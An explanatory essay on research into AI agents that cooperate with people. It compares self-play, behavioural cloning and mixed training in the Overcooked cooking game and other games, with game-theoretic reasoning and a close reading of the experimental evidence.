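# Does AI That Cooperates with People Need Human Data, or Is Self-Play Enough?

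## The question and the terms it uses

Research on human-AI coordination is about AI systems that share a task with a person, such as a household robot that helps with the cooking or a car that merges into human traffic. Most of these systems learn by practice, and they need far more of it than people can give. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained each of their agents (programs that choose actions) for a billion steps of a cooking game, but collected 60,000 steps of human play. So something else has to take the person's place during training, such as a copy of the agent, a model built from recordings of people, or a mixture of the two. Researchers disagree about which of these makes the best partner.

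Two cooks in a narrow kitchen have to carry onions to a pot and soup to a serving counter. The only free floor is a single loop of squares on which they cannot pass each other, so the work goes smoothly when both walk in the same direction. One cook is an AI that has only ever cooked with itself, and in training it has settled on one direction for each part of the job. The other is a person, who will go either way. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, paired people with agents like this in such a kitchen, and the two cooks often collided until the person gave way. They report this as an impression from watching the games, not as a measurement. Would the agent have done better if it had practised with a model of real people, or would a wider variety of artificial cooks have been enough?

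### Terms

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. The *reward* is the score a player receives after each step, and *reinforcement learning* changes a policy by trial and error so that it collects more reward. In a *common-payoff game*, such as the kitchen, all players receive the same reward. *Self-play* is training in which an agent plays with copies of itself. A *convention* is one of several equally good ways to coordinate, such as clockwise traffic, and it works only if both partners follow it.

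J(a, b) is the average total reward when policy a cooks with policy b. Self-play searches for the policy π with the highest J(π, π), which doesn't depend on how π does with any other partner. The *best response* to a policy p is the policy π with the highest J(π, p). Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, point out that if anyone could accurately predict how people will act, cooperating with them would reduce to learning a best response to the prediction. Much of the argument over human data is about how accurate that prediction has to be, and whether a large enough collection of invented partners can replace it.

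Researchers usually get a prediction by *behavioural cloning*. They record people playing and train a model to output the action the person took in each recorded situation. Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen, divided the recordings in two and cloned a separate model from each half. They then trained an agent by reinforcement learning with one clone as its partner. Strouse and colleagues later named this method *behavioural cloning play*, or BCP. Carroll and colleagues kept the other clone out of the agent's training and used it as a *human proxy*, a stand-in for people in tests.

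Strouse and colleagues' own method, *fictitious co-play* (FCP), does not use a clone in training. It trains 32 agents separately by self-play and keeps a frozen copy of each at three levels of skill: untrained, half-trained and fully trained. A new agent then learns a best response to the whole pool, meaning it maximises the average of J(π, p) over all the frozen partners p.

*Distribution shift* is a mismatch between the situations an agent trained on and the ones it meets afterwards. In one of Carroll and colleagues' kitchens, the self-play agents used only the upper of two pots. People used both, and the agent would wait for soup from the upper pot while the person filled the lower one. Clones have the same weakness, because a small error takes them into situations absent from the recordings, where they make more errors. Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) cite the standard bound in *On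 the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, a study of human-robot interaction. Under this bound, a model with error rate ε on its test data can accumulate errors on the order of εT² over T steps.

*Zero-shot coordination* means cooperating well with a partner one has never trained or practised with. Under Hu and colleagues' stricter definition, neither side has any record of the other's behaviour, and each can assume that the other's designers also built it to cooperate with strangers. A BCP agent doesn't meet this stricter definition because its training relies on recordings of people. Strouse and colleagues use the looser sense, now the common one, which allows BCP and FCP to be compared on equal terms.

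### The Overcooked game

Much of the evidence comes from one game, which Carroll and colleagues built as a simplified version of the commercial video game Overcooked. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) count more than 700 papers that have used the game to study zero-shot coordination.

Two cooks on a grid try to deliver as many soups as possible before time runs out. On each step, a cook moves one square up, down, left or right, stays still, or interacts with whatever is in front. To make and deliver a soup, the cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, transfer it to a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Onions and dishes are unlimited. Each delivery gives both cooks 20 points.

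The scores in the table come from *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained ten self-play agents for each of the five standard kitchens, each from a different random start. They scored every agent paired with a copy of itself and then in *cross-play*, where agents from separate training runs cook together.

| Kitchen | Coordination problem | Score with own copy | Score in cross-play |
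|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | There is very little floor, and the cooks easily block each other | 259 | 257 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook has a separate room, one better placed for filling pots and the other for serving, so each should do the job that suits the room | 278 | 278 |
| Coordination Ring | The floor is a single loop, and both cooks must go round it the same way | 214 | 96 |
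| Forced Coordination | One cook has the onions and dishes, the other has the pots and serving counter, and neither can finish a soup alone | 199 | 138 |
| Counter Circuit | Each cook can work alone by walking round a long loop, but passing onions across the central counter is faster | 163 | 59 |

In Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages, separately trained agents already cooperate well, so good cross-play scores there are little evidence of a training method's quality. For the other three kitchens, Gessler and colleagues tested whether clashing conventions were really the problem. They let the agents play each other, saved every tenth situation, and then trained each agent further with a copy of itself, starting from those situations. Different agents never trained together, so they had no chance to agree on a convention. The gap between the two scores fell from 61 points to 8 in Forced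 Coordination and from 104 to 44 in Counter Circuit. Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the failure comes from unfamiliar situations, and that the original game is not a suitable test of zero-shot coordination.

That conclusion fits Forced Coordination better than it fits the ring, where 71 of the 118 points remained. It also rests on agents playing with other agents. But Gessler and colleagues found something similar when a person played with the agents that Carroll and colleagues had released. When the person left plates on several counters, the agents stopped making progress, including the one trained with human data.

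Scores from different papers are hard to compare. Carroll and colleagues ran games of 400 steps. Strouse and colleagues replaced the onions with tomatoes and ran games of 540 steps when agents played together and 300 steps (one minute) when agents played with people. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) notes that the versions in use differ vastly in difficulty.

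### Human data and partner models are separate choices

Anyone who builds a cooperative agent decides whether to use human data and whether the agent, when choosing an action, should plan with an explicit prediction of what its partner will do. People debating the need for human data often treat these two decisions as one.

Swamy and colleagues describe three options for a robot that works near a person. A *model-free* robot learns what to do without predicting the person's actions. A *model-based* robot learns to predict those actions, as it might learn to predict any other part of its surroundings, and plans around the prediction. A robot with a "theory of mind" also assumes that the person is pursuing a goal, which it tries to infer.

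An agent's prediction of its partner may or may not draw on human data. In *Too many cooks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) built an agent for a related cooking game that keeps a running estimate of the job its partner is doing, such as chopping the tomato. Each move by the partner raises the probability of the jobs for which that move would be sensible, and the agent plans its own work around the most likely division of labour. The method, Bayesian Delegation, uses an explicit model of the partner but no training on human data. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) used human data to build an agent called Diplodocus. It plays a version of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of alliances, in which players can't send each other messages. On each turn, it predicts the other players' likely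 moves with the help of a policy trained to imitate human games, and plans its own move around them.

| | No human data in training | Human data in training |
|---|---|---|
| Acts without an explicit prediction of its partner | FCP, by Strouse and colleagues | BCP, by Carroll and colleagues |
| Plans with an explicit model of its partner | Bayesian Delegation, by Wang and colleagues | Diplodocus, by Bakhtin and colleagues |

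BCP is the confusing entry because it is model-free but still uses human data. The agent practises with a clone, a model trained on human play, though in four of the five kitchens Carroll and colleagues started it on pure self-play and brought the clone in gradually. BCP counts as model-free because the learning algorithm treats the clone's moves as part of the environment, much like the soup's cooking time, and the trained agent chooses actions directly from what it observes, without the clone. Carroll and colleagues also gave a cloned human to a planner, which searched for the best actions given the clone's predicted moves. That planner belongs in the same cell as Diplodocus. They built another planner without human data. It computed the best joint plan for both cooks, took the first step and planned again after seeing what the partner did. Its only model of the partner was the assumption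 that the partner would follow the plan.

Strouse and colleagues asked whether model-free reinforcement learning without human data could produce agents that collaborate with people they have not met. Because the question specifies both the learning method and the absence of human data, a positive answer would show that such agents are possible but leave open whether a planner with no human data, or a model-free agent with some, does better.

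The line between the rows is not perfectly sharp either. Zhang and colleagues trained an agent with a pool of self-play partners in many different kitchens. They also trained its network to use its internal summary of the game so far to predict the kitchen's next state, which depends partly on what the partner does. The agent does not plan with this prediction, so it belongs in the model-free row. But the network still formed some model of its partner, although nobody had built one in. A simple classifier could use the internal summary to predict, better than chance, whether the partner was at an early, middle or late stage of its own training.

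### Where human data can enter

"Uses human data" covers several quite different things. Recordings of people, or the text they have written, can serve:

- As a policy to copy. Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, trained a network called DipNet to imitate the moves in more than 150,000 human games of Diplomacy, and used the result as the starting point for self-play.
- As a training partner. BCP does this with a single clone. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, train a model that can generate many different partners, from human recordings or from the games of simulated agents.
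- As an anchor. Diplodocus chooses moves that score well, minus a penalty that grows with the distance between its policy and one imitated from people. A heavy penalty keeps it close to human habits, and a light one lets it go after reward.
- As the source of maps and starting positions. A driving simulator can take its roads and the initial positions of the cars from recorded traffic and then leave all the driving to self-play. The agent practises in situations that people really get into, without imitating what they did next. Gessler and colleagues' experiment shows how much starting positions alone can matter, although theirs came from agents' games.
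- In pretraining. A language model has learned from human text before anyone trains it to cooperate, so self-play that begins with such a model already contains a great deal of human data. Bakhtin and colleagues give the reason this matters: agents that learned to communicate by self-play from scratch would almost certainly not arrive at English.
- In testing. Strouse and colleagues kept recordings out of FCP's training, but they made a human proxy from half of the recordings they had, and they chose the pool of 32 partners after comparing how agents trained with pools of different sizes scored with that proxy.

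Testing an agent with live participants is different from training it on recordings of people. Strouse and colleagues had 114 people play with their finished agents, and Zhang and colleagues had 73. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) tested its agents with 40 people and with proxies trained on human demonstrations. When researchers call an agent "trained without human data", they mean that no recordings went into its training, though human behaviour may still have influenced its design.

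### Three positions

Carroll and colleagues argue that human data are needed because self-play prepares an agent only for partners like itself, so training an agent to work with people should account for how people behave. Strouse and colleagues argue that self-play is enough if the practice partners vary in their conventions and skill. A third group adds human data to self-play. Bakhtin and colleagues do this in Diplomacy, and Liang and colleagues do it in the kitchen game, where they use a small set of human recordings to make the simulated partners play more like people.

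## Why self-play succeeded in competitive games, and what changes in cooperative ones

Self-play became known through games that one side wins and the other loses. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned by imitating the games of strong human players. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from the rules and random moves, played only against itself, and beat that earlier program by 100 games to none. Most of the systems that followed in chess, poker and video games also learned without recordings of human play.

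| System | Game | Recordings of people used in training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Go | None | Beat the AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Chess, shogi and Go | None | Beat a leading program in each game |
| Libratus (2017) | Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em poker | None | Beat four top professionals |
| Pluribus (2019) | Six-player no-limit Texas hold'em poker | None | Beat elite professionals |
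| OpenAI Five (2019) | Dota 2, a battle between two teams of five | None | Beat the world champions 2–0 |
| AlphaStar (2019) | StarCraft II, a war game played in real time | Replays of human games | Rated above 99.8% of ranked players |

People still contributed in cases marked "None." During its match, Libratus used the nights to work out better replies to bets that its human opponents had been making. OpenAI Five played its latest version in 80% of its training games and older versions in the rest. But Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that team members who knew the game designed its reward, which included points for things like collecting resources. Hand-written scripts also decided the order in which its heroes bought items.

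AlphaStar is the exception in the table, and its designers measured how much the human games mattered. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained the network to imitate human replays. During reinforcement learning, they penalised it for drifting from this imitation, and in some games they rewarded it for following a strategy taken from a human game, such as the order in which a player put up buildings. They then removed these uses of human data in a smaller experiment, with one map and one match-up, and compared Elo ratings. A 400-point Elo lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

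| How the agent used human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 149 |
| Imitation only, with no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Imitation as the starting point for reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, plus the penalty for drifting from the imitation | 1,400 |
| The same, plus rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

An agent at 149 is barely better than one that never moves, which defines zero on the scale. Vinyals and colleagues attribute the failure to the difficulty of exploration. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will use aircraft badly at first and lose more often, so trial and error leads it back to ground units. To discover that aircraft are worth building, it would have to make thousands of correct decisions in a row by chance, and human replays already contain those decisions. A longer run might have closed some of the gap, but the experiment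 still gives a reason for using human data that has nothing to do with cooperation: some games are too large to explore from scratch.

### The guarantee in two-player zero-sum games

In a *zero-sum game*, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Here J(a, b) is the first player's average score only, and the opponent, playing b, scores −J(a, b). A pair of policies a\* and b\* is an *equilibrium* if neither player can do better by changing policy alone:

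J(a, b\*) ≤ J(a\*, b\*) ≤ J(a\*, b), for every a and every b.

The left half means that the first player gains nothing by leaving a\*. The right half means that the opponent, who wants J to be low, can't lower it by leaving b\*. The score in the middle is the *value* of the game, v. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite game of this kind has an equilibrium if the players may choose at random among their moves.

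The right half alone guarantees that J(a\*, b) is at least v for every b. The agent's average score will not fall below v, whether the opponent is a copy of the agent, a grandmaster or a beginner pressing buttons at random. Computing a\* requires no information about people. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, v is 0, and a player who picks each move at random with equal probability averages 0 against anybody.

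Equilibrium policies can also be mixed and matched, a property called *interchangeability*. Suppose one laboratory finds the equilibrium (a₁, b₁) and another finds (a₂, b₂). Applying the two halves of the definition in turn gives

J(a₁, b₁) ≤ J(a₁, b₂) ≤ J(a₂, b₂) ≤ J(a₂, b₁) ≤ J(a₁, b₁).

The chain begins and ends with the same number, so every score in it equals v. The first laboratory's a₁ therefore does as well against the second laboratory's b₂ as against the b₁ it trained against, and the laboratories don't need to agree on a convention.

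Self-play is a sensible way to look for such a policy, although the simplest version can cycle, as when an agent learns to beat rock with paper, then paper with scissors, then scissors with rock. *Fictitious self-play* avoids this by training each new policy as a best response to an even mixture of all the earlier ones. As Vinyals and colleagues note, the mixture converges to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. The theory doesn't cover every game in the table, because with three or more players an equilibrium policy no longer guarantees a minimum score. Pluribus played against five opponents at once, so its success was an experimental result that no theorem guaranteed. The same limit applies to Diplomacy, which has seven players.

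Even in two-player games, a trained network only approximates a\*, and the approximation can be bad in positions that self-play rarely reaches. KataGo, a Go program trained by self-play, plays far above human level. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program purely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo itself. The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. An equilibrium player who takes black and white equally often would score at least half on average against any opponent.

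Amateurs could beat the attacker, but it won against KataGo because KataGo could be lured into leaving a large ring of its own stones open to capture. The attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, and human experts learned to use the same strategy without computer help. A policy's *exploitability* is the gap between the value of the game and what the policy guarantees, and an attacker like this one gives a lower bound on it.

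People have found weaknesses in other systems too. After the championship match, OpenAI let the public play OpenAI Five for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, including 3,140 that its opponents abandoned, but 29 teams beat it. Berner and colleagues ran the event partly to see whether creative play could beat it consistently.

The guarantee is therefore weaker in practice than in theory. But exploiting KataGo required an opponent that searched for its mistakes, and ordinary human opponents mostly make mistakes of their own, which help the agent.

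### What changes when the players share a reward

In a common-payoff game both players want J(a, b) to be high. An equilibrium is again a pair that neither player can improve by changing alone, but now the condition reads

J(a, b\*) ≤ J(a\*, b\*) ≥ J(a\*, b).

In the cooperative game, the right-hand inequality is reversed. If an agent sticks to a\*, the equilibrium score is now the most it can get with a partner, whereas against an opponent it was the least. The partner can lower the score by deviating from the equilibrium, and the definition doesn't limit how far it can fall.

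In a cooperative game, the worst case is a partner who sabotages the work. In the Forced Coordination kitchen, where neither cook can finish a soup alone, a partner who stands still brings the score to zero whatever the agent does. Every policy there has the same worst case, so looking for the policy whose worst case is best doesn't help the agent choose.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difference with a pair of small game trees. The AI moves left or right, and then the person moves left or right. One set of payoffs fits both trees:

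| AI's move | Payoff if the person goes left | Payoff if the person goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 8 |
| Right | 3 | 7 |

In the competitive game, the numbers are the AI's winnings, and the person tries to keep them low. If the AI goes left, a perfect opponent also goes left, and the AI gets 1. If the AI goes right, the best such an opponent can do is hold it to 3. So the AI goes right and expects to get 3. If the person mistakenly goes right too, the AI gets 7.

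If both players receive the number, the AI goes left, expecting a perfect partner to go right so that they both get 8. If the AI went right, they could get at most 7. But if the AI goes left and the person also goes left by mistake, they both get 1, the worst result in the tree.

In the cooperative game, the AI's best move depends on how often the person blunders. If the chance of a blunder is p, going left earns 8 − 7p on average and going right earns 7 − 4p, so going right is better once p is above one third. An agent trained with a perfect partner never learns this, because p is zero in its training.

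Knowing p would help in the competitive game as well. There, going left earns 1 + 7p and going right earns 3 + 4p, so an AI facing someone who blunders more than two thirds of the time should switch to going left. An AI that ignores p and always goes right still averages at least 3. An AI that doesn't know how people play therefore misses some extra winnings in competition, but it can lose most of the score in cooperation.

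Two partners can fail even if neither makes a mistake, because their conventions may clash. Strouse and colleagues give the example of two agents who meet head-on and have to step aside in compatible ways.

Suppose there are k equally good conventions, and a pair scores 1 if both partners follow the same one and 0 if they don't. Self-play will settle on one of them, and the agent will score a perfect 1 with its own copy. If separate training runs settle on each convention equally often, two agents from different runs match with probability

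k × (1/k)² = 1/k.

The average cross-play score is therefore 1/2 with two conventions and 1/10 with ten. Every agent in the experiment has found an optimal equilibrium, but the equilibria are no longer interchangeable, so a pair that combines half of one with half of another usually scores nothing.

In the Coordination Ring kitchen, where agents can travel in either of two directions, Gessler and colleagues' agents scored slightly less than half as much when paired with each other as with copies of themselves, though unfamiliar situations accounted for part of that loss. Conventions can be much stranger than a direction of travel. Carroll and colleagues mention agents trained on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. These agents used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was safe to play, which no person would guess.

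The same toy game shows what human data could add. Suppose 70% of people use one of four conventions and the other three are equally rare. An agent that picked its convention by self-play scores 1/4 with people on average. An agent that has seen recordings of people adopts the popular convention and scores 0.7. If people were spread evenly over all four conventions, the recordings would not help, because any convention the agent chose would score 1/4.

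An agent can also learn its partner's convention without human data if the game lasts for many rounds and each partner keeps to one convention. It can watch what its partner does in the first round and copy it from then on, losing at most one round. But plain self-play gives an agent no reason to learn to adapt this way, because its own copy never does anything unexpected.

Most real tasks mix competition and cooperation. Drivers compete for space at a junction but all want to avoid a crash, so the zero-sum guarantee doesn't apply to self-play for driving either.

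### Agents that teamed up with people

Two well-known systems trained without human data played on the same side as people, apparently with success. Both were built for team games, where the sides compete but the members of each side share a goal. An equilibrium policy for a team specifies what every member does. When a person replaces one of the members, the team is no longer following that policy and the equilibrium guarantee no longer holds, so the agents and the person face a cooperative problem within a competitive game.

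In Capture the Flag, two teams in a maze each try to carry the other team's flag back to their own base. Players can tag opponents to send them back to their starting point. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained 30 agents together for about 450,000 games on randomly generated maps. Each game matched four agents of similar skill in two teams of two. Each agent saw only its own screen and had no private channel to its teammate. This training was broader than plain self-play because an agent's teammates were other members of the population and changed from game to game.

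The researchers then recruited 40 people with experience of first-person games and ran five tournaments of eight people each. After two practice games, each person played seven games in randomly assembled teams of people and agents. The participants couldn't talk to each other and didn't know which players were agents. Pairs of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than pairs of people. People beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and these mixed teams won 5% of the time. Jaderberg and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents can cooperate with teammates they have never met. A later article, *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), reports that the participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players, but gives no figures for the survey.

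OpenAI Five's training was closer to plain self-play, with copies of one network controlling all five heroes on a team. OpenAI then let people control some of the heroes, without training the network further, and was surprised at how well it worked. Its testers said they felt supported by the bots and learned from them. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that 18,689 people tried the cooperative mode. OpenAI's account doesn't compare the bots with any other teammates or measure how well they coordinated.

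One player, Sheever, said she was touched that a bot had sacrificed its hero for hers. She thought it had trusted her to know what she was doing, and she admitted that she hadn't known. Her story is fairly similar to the cooperative game tree, where the AI relies entirely on its partner being as competent as itself.

Carroll and colleagues object that in both games the advantage may come from the AI's individual ability. A very strong player improves almost any team, even one whose members ignore each other. The Capture the Flag agents hit 80% of the opponents they tried to tag, compared with 48% for people, and reacted to a newly visible opponent in about 258 milliseconds, compared with 559. Accuracy and speed don't explain everything, since agents with a built-in delay of 267 milliseconds still lost only 21% of games to strong human players. But the rest of the advantage may also come from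 individual skills, such as finding the way through a maze and knowing when to attack.

The 5% figure is consistent with this objection. Jaderberg and colleagues calculated a team's Elo rating by adding up its members' ratings, which ignores how well two players suit each other. On that scale, when a person and an agent face two agents, one agent on each side cancels out, leaving the gap between a person and an agent. Winning 5% of the time means odds of 1 to 19. Two people facing two agents have twice the gap, which squares the odds to 1 to 361. With 40 people playing seven games each, at most 140 games could have set two people against two agents, so one would expect the people to win none, and they won none. Adding up individual skill is enough to explain these results, so we can't tell from the win rates whether the agents coordinated well or badly with people.

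The participants' ratings are better evidence, because people were judging how it felt to work with the agents. But the agents were also winning, so it is hard to tell whether participants liked them for cooperating or for being strong players.

Jaderberg and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment without opponents, using a variant called "fetch" in which two players collect as many flags as they can. A pair of their best agents scored 37 flags per match, against 14 for the game's scripted bots and 9 for a pair trained by self-play with the game's standard points as reward. Tagging can't explain that difference, but navigation still could. Both players in each pair were also copies of the same agent. Replacing one copy with a person would test what the human tournament left open.

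Researchers could also hold individual skill constant by taking two agents that score equally well with their own copies but trained with different partners, and pairing each with the same people. A difference in team scores would then reflect how well the agents fit with people. Another option is to compare an agent with the best response to its test partner. If the best response scores much higher, the partner's clumsiness can't fully explain the agent's low score.

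Carroll and colleagues made this last comparison in the kitchen game, using a human proxy as the partner. They included agents trained in a population evolved by the same general method as the Capture the Flag agents. These agents did very well with each other, but with the proxy they struggled to match even a simple clone of human play and fell far short of the best response. Strouse and colleagues suggest that a population helps less than expected here because agents that share a reward and train together tend to end up playing the same way, so each meets little more variety than it would in self-play.

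## The case for training on human data

A self-play agent trains only with itself, so working with any person is a distribution shift, and in a common-payoff game nothing limits how much this can hurt performance. Carroll and colleagues therefore predicted that agents trained with other AI agents would do much worse with people than with each other, and that adding human data to training would recover much of the loss. Their research group, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, announced a blog post whose title summarizes their position, in *Rohin Shah and Micah Carroll Publish "Collaborating with Humans Requires Understanding Them"* (2019).

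"Understanding" here means predicting what people will do. It doesn't include finding out what they want, because both cooks know from the start that soups earn points, so the agent only has to coordinate. In a harder problem called an *assistance game*, only the person knows the objective, and the agent has to learn it while coordinating.

The wider the range of partners an agent has to suit, the less it can coordinate with any of them, which is the problem with preparing it for every possible partner instead of training it on human data. For example, two strangers who must both say "heads" or both say "tails" will probably manage it, but someone who has to match an arbitrary machine can only guess. An agent could also start with no knowledge of people and adapt to each partner, but it would then still be learning about people, just during the job.

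### The experiment in simulation

Carroll and colleagues recruited pairs of people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and recorded games of about 1,200 steps. They discarded pairs whose score was below roughly what one person could have achieved alone. That left 12 to 17 games per kitchen, or about 18,000 steps, to divide between the clone used in training and the human proxy used in testing.

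With so little data, a clone trained on the raw grid would have handled new situations poorly, so the researchers gave it 64 hand-chosen numbers, such as its position relative to the nearest onion, dish and pot. The clones still got stuck at times, for instance by repeatedly walking into each other, so the researchers added a rule that made a clone act at random after three steps in the same place. They trained five clones on each half of the data and picked one from each group. For the proxy, they chose a slightly better player because a real person would probably outscore a clone.

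The quality of the clones varied by kitchen. In Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, most of them scored about as well when paired with their own copies as an average person did. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, they were much worse.

The researchers then paired several kinds of agent with the proxy and averaged the scores over 100 games of 400 steps. They repeated the training from five random starts.

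| Agent | Partner in training | Result with the human proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Its own copy | Far below its score with its own copy, and struggled to match the clone |
| Population training | Two other agents | Much the same as self-play |
| The clone itself | None, since it only imitates recordings | Usually between the self-play agents and BCP |
| BCP | The clone | Better than self-play and population training |
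| "Gold standard" | The human proxy | The benchmark, which BCP approached but did not reach |

In population training, three agents practised together in all possible pairs, and a copy of a better agent, with slightly altered learning settings, regularly replaced the worst. BCP started with self-play in most kitchens because agents that practised with a competent clone from the start could collect the reward while the clone did the work, and never learned to cook well.

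The gold-standard agent trained with the proxy, so its score is roughly what a good partner could achieve with the proxy. That score was lower than what the self-play agents achieved with their own copies, so part of the drop in their scores when paired with the proxy came from the proxy's lack of skill. The proxy's lack of skill doesn't explain why they scored lower than the gold-standard agent.

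These results somewhat overstate how well BCP works with real people. The clone and the proxy learned from the same pool of players, with the same 64 numbers as input and the same kind of network, so the BCP agent was tested with a partner much like the one it trained with. Carroll and colleagues accept that the clone is probably closer to the proxy than to a real person.

### The test with people

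They next recruited 60 people and assigned each to one type of agent: self-play, population training or BCP. Each participant played all five kitchens in the same order. BCP teams scored higher than both other types in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. In some kitchens they also outscored pairs of people, which an agent that merely imitated those people would be unlikely to do.

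An analysis of variance, which tests whether group averages differ by more than chance would explain, found a difference between the agents (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01). In pairwise comparisons, BCP beat self-play (p = .01) and population training (p < .01). The effect was weaker than in simulation.

The result also depends partly on which games are counted. The researchers removed 41 games, some because the recording was broken or the person did nothing, and many because the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way. They suspected that these participants, who knew they were playing with an AI, were trying to find its limits. When the researchers repeated the analysis with the removed games included, BCP still beat population training (p < .01), but its lead over self-play fell just short of statistical significance (p = .06). The overall difference fell to F(2,250) = 4.10, which the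 paper reports as p < .01 but which works out at about p = .02.

The analysis also treated each game as a separate data point, although each person played up to five. Games by the same person aren't independent, and with about 20 people per agent, the uncertainty is probably larger than the p-values indicate. After the study, Carroll and colleagues improved the agents' training settings and reran the simulations but not the games with people, which could explain some of the difference between the two sets of results.

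The study is decent evidence that BCP produced a better partner than population training did, and suggestive evidence that it produced a better one than plain self-play.

The researchers' observations of the games fit their explanation. In Asymmetric Advantages, where the self-play agents waited at the upper pot, BCP agents used whichever pot was better at the time. In Coordination Ring, a BCP agent fetching soup with a dish kept trying to take the shorter path even with a person in the way, much as the self-play and population agents did. But when it carried onions, it tended to take whichever path the person's route left clear.

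Carroll and colleagues think the effect shrank because people adapt too. In Cramped Room, the self-play and population agents always delivered soup by stepping right and then down, even with someone standing in the top right corner. Participants worked this out and stayed clear of the corner. The proxy never learns during a game, so the rigid agents got no such help in simulation. BCP gained less from people's flexibility because it gave them less to adapt to, and it couldn't have learned to exploit that flexibility because it had trained with a clone that never changed its behaviour.

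The researchers also checked how well each policy predicted the participants' moves. The clones did reasonably well, and the self-play and population agents did badly. Self-play trains an agent to work with partners that act as it does, and the participants acted differently. BCP's training partner was a poor model of people in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, and Carroll and colleagues speculate that this is why BCP didn't perform as well in those kitchens. Five kitchens are too few to test that explanation.

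### When the prediction is wrong

Carroll and colleagues' experiment with planners is less encouraging than the BCP results about how good the human model has to be. It required so much computation that they could run it in only two kitchens, in 100-step games whose scores they multiplied by four.

When paired with a copy of itself, the planner without human data scored higher than the reinforcement-learning agents. Its score fell sharply when it was paired with the proxy, apparently because it planned for a partner that moved with perfect efficiency, and the proxy, like the people it imitated, was much slower. A planner that used the exact proxy as its partner model did well. But when the planner used the training clone as its model and played with the proxy, the two often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and scored little or nothing.

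The loops arose partly because the researchers made the clone and the proxy always take their most probable action, to reduce the computation needed for the search. The planner had no randomness either. If two such cooks return to an earlier situation, they will repeat the same moves indefinitely. In the reinforcement-learning experiments, the clone kept its randomness, which breaks such loops.

Even so, the result limits what we can conclude about human data. Carroll and colleagues hoped that if a naive human model already helped, more sophisticated ones would help more. That held for BCP, whose agent could learn by trial and error to cope with the clone's oddities, but not for a planner that relied on the clone's prediction at every step. In that experiment, only an exact model of the partner was good enough.

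### Learning a convention from a few observations

An agent may not need a full model of a person. If a group already shares a convention, a few observations might be enough to identify it, and self-play could supply the rest. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) developed a method based on this idea in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*. They treat a convention as one of several equilibria and assume that the people the agent will join are already playing one of them, which the agent must find.

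In *observationally augmented self-play* (OSP), agents train together in simulation, and each agent i tries to maximise

(expected reward of πᵢ) + λ × Σ log πᵢ(a | s),

where the sum runs over the recorded pairs of a situation s and the action a that player i took in it. The first term is ordinary self-play. The second rewards the agent for giving a high probability to the recorded actions, and λ sets its weight. The recordings may cover only a few situations, but in many games a choice in one situation settles what is sensible in others. If the recordings show a car keeping left, self-play can work out for itself how left-hand traffic should behave at the next corner.

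Lerer and Peysakhovich also proved a result for a simpler learning rule, in which two players take turns switching to a best response. The result applies to games where one player's move toward a convention makes it more worthwhile for the other to move toward it too. If the players would have reached the recorded convention anyway, starting from the recorded actions never prevents them from reaching it. For some recordings, it also brings them to the convention from starting points that would otherwise have led elsewhere.

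They tested the full method in three games:

- In a traffic game, ten agents crossed a grid to reach their goals and lost points for collisions. Across 20 training runs, self-play settled on driving on the left in some and on the right in others, and an agent from one kind of run did badly among agents from the other. Twenty observations, two per agent, were enough for OSP to pick the right side. Behavioural cloning from the same 20 observations produced a poor driver.
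- In a language game, a speaker knew which of three landmarks was the goal and told a listener with one of 20 symbols. The pair could assign symbols to landmarks in 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways. Cloning was enough to produce a good speaker, which only had to learn three symbols. A cloned listener, which also had to find its way to the landmark, failed badly, while OSP did well with relatively few observations.
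- In a *stag hunt*, each player could step on a plant for 1 point, or both could step on a stag together for 5 points each. Hunting is useless until the partner hunts too, so self-play with the normal rewards never discovered it. With a moderate number of observations of hunters, OSP often did.

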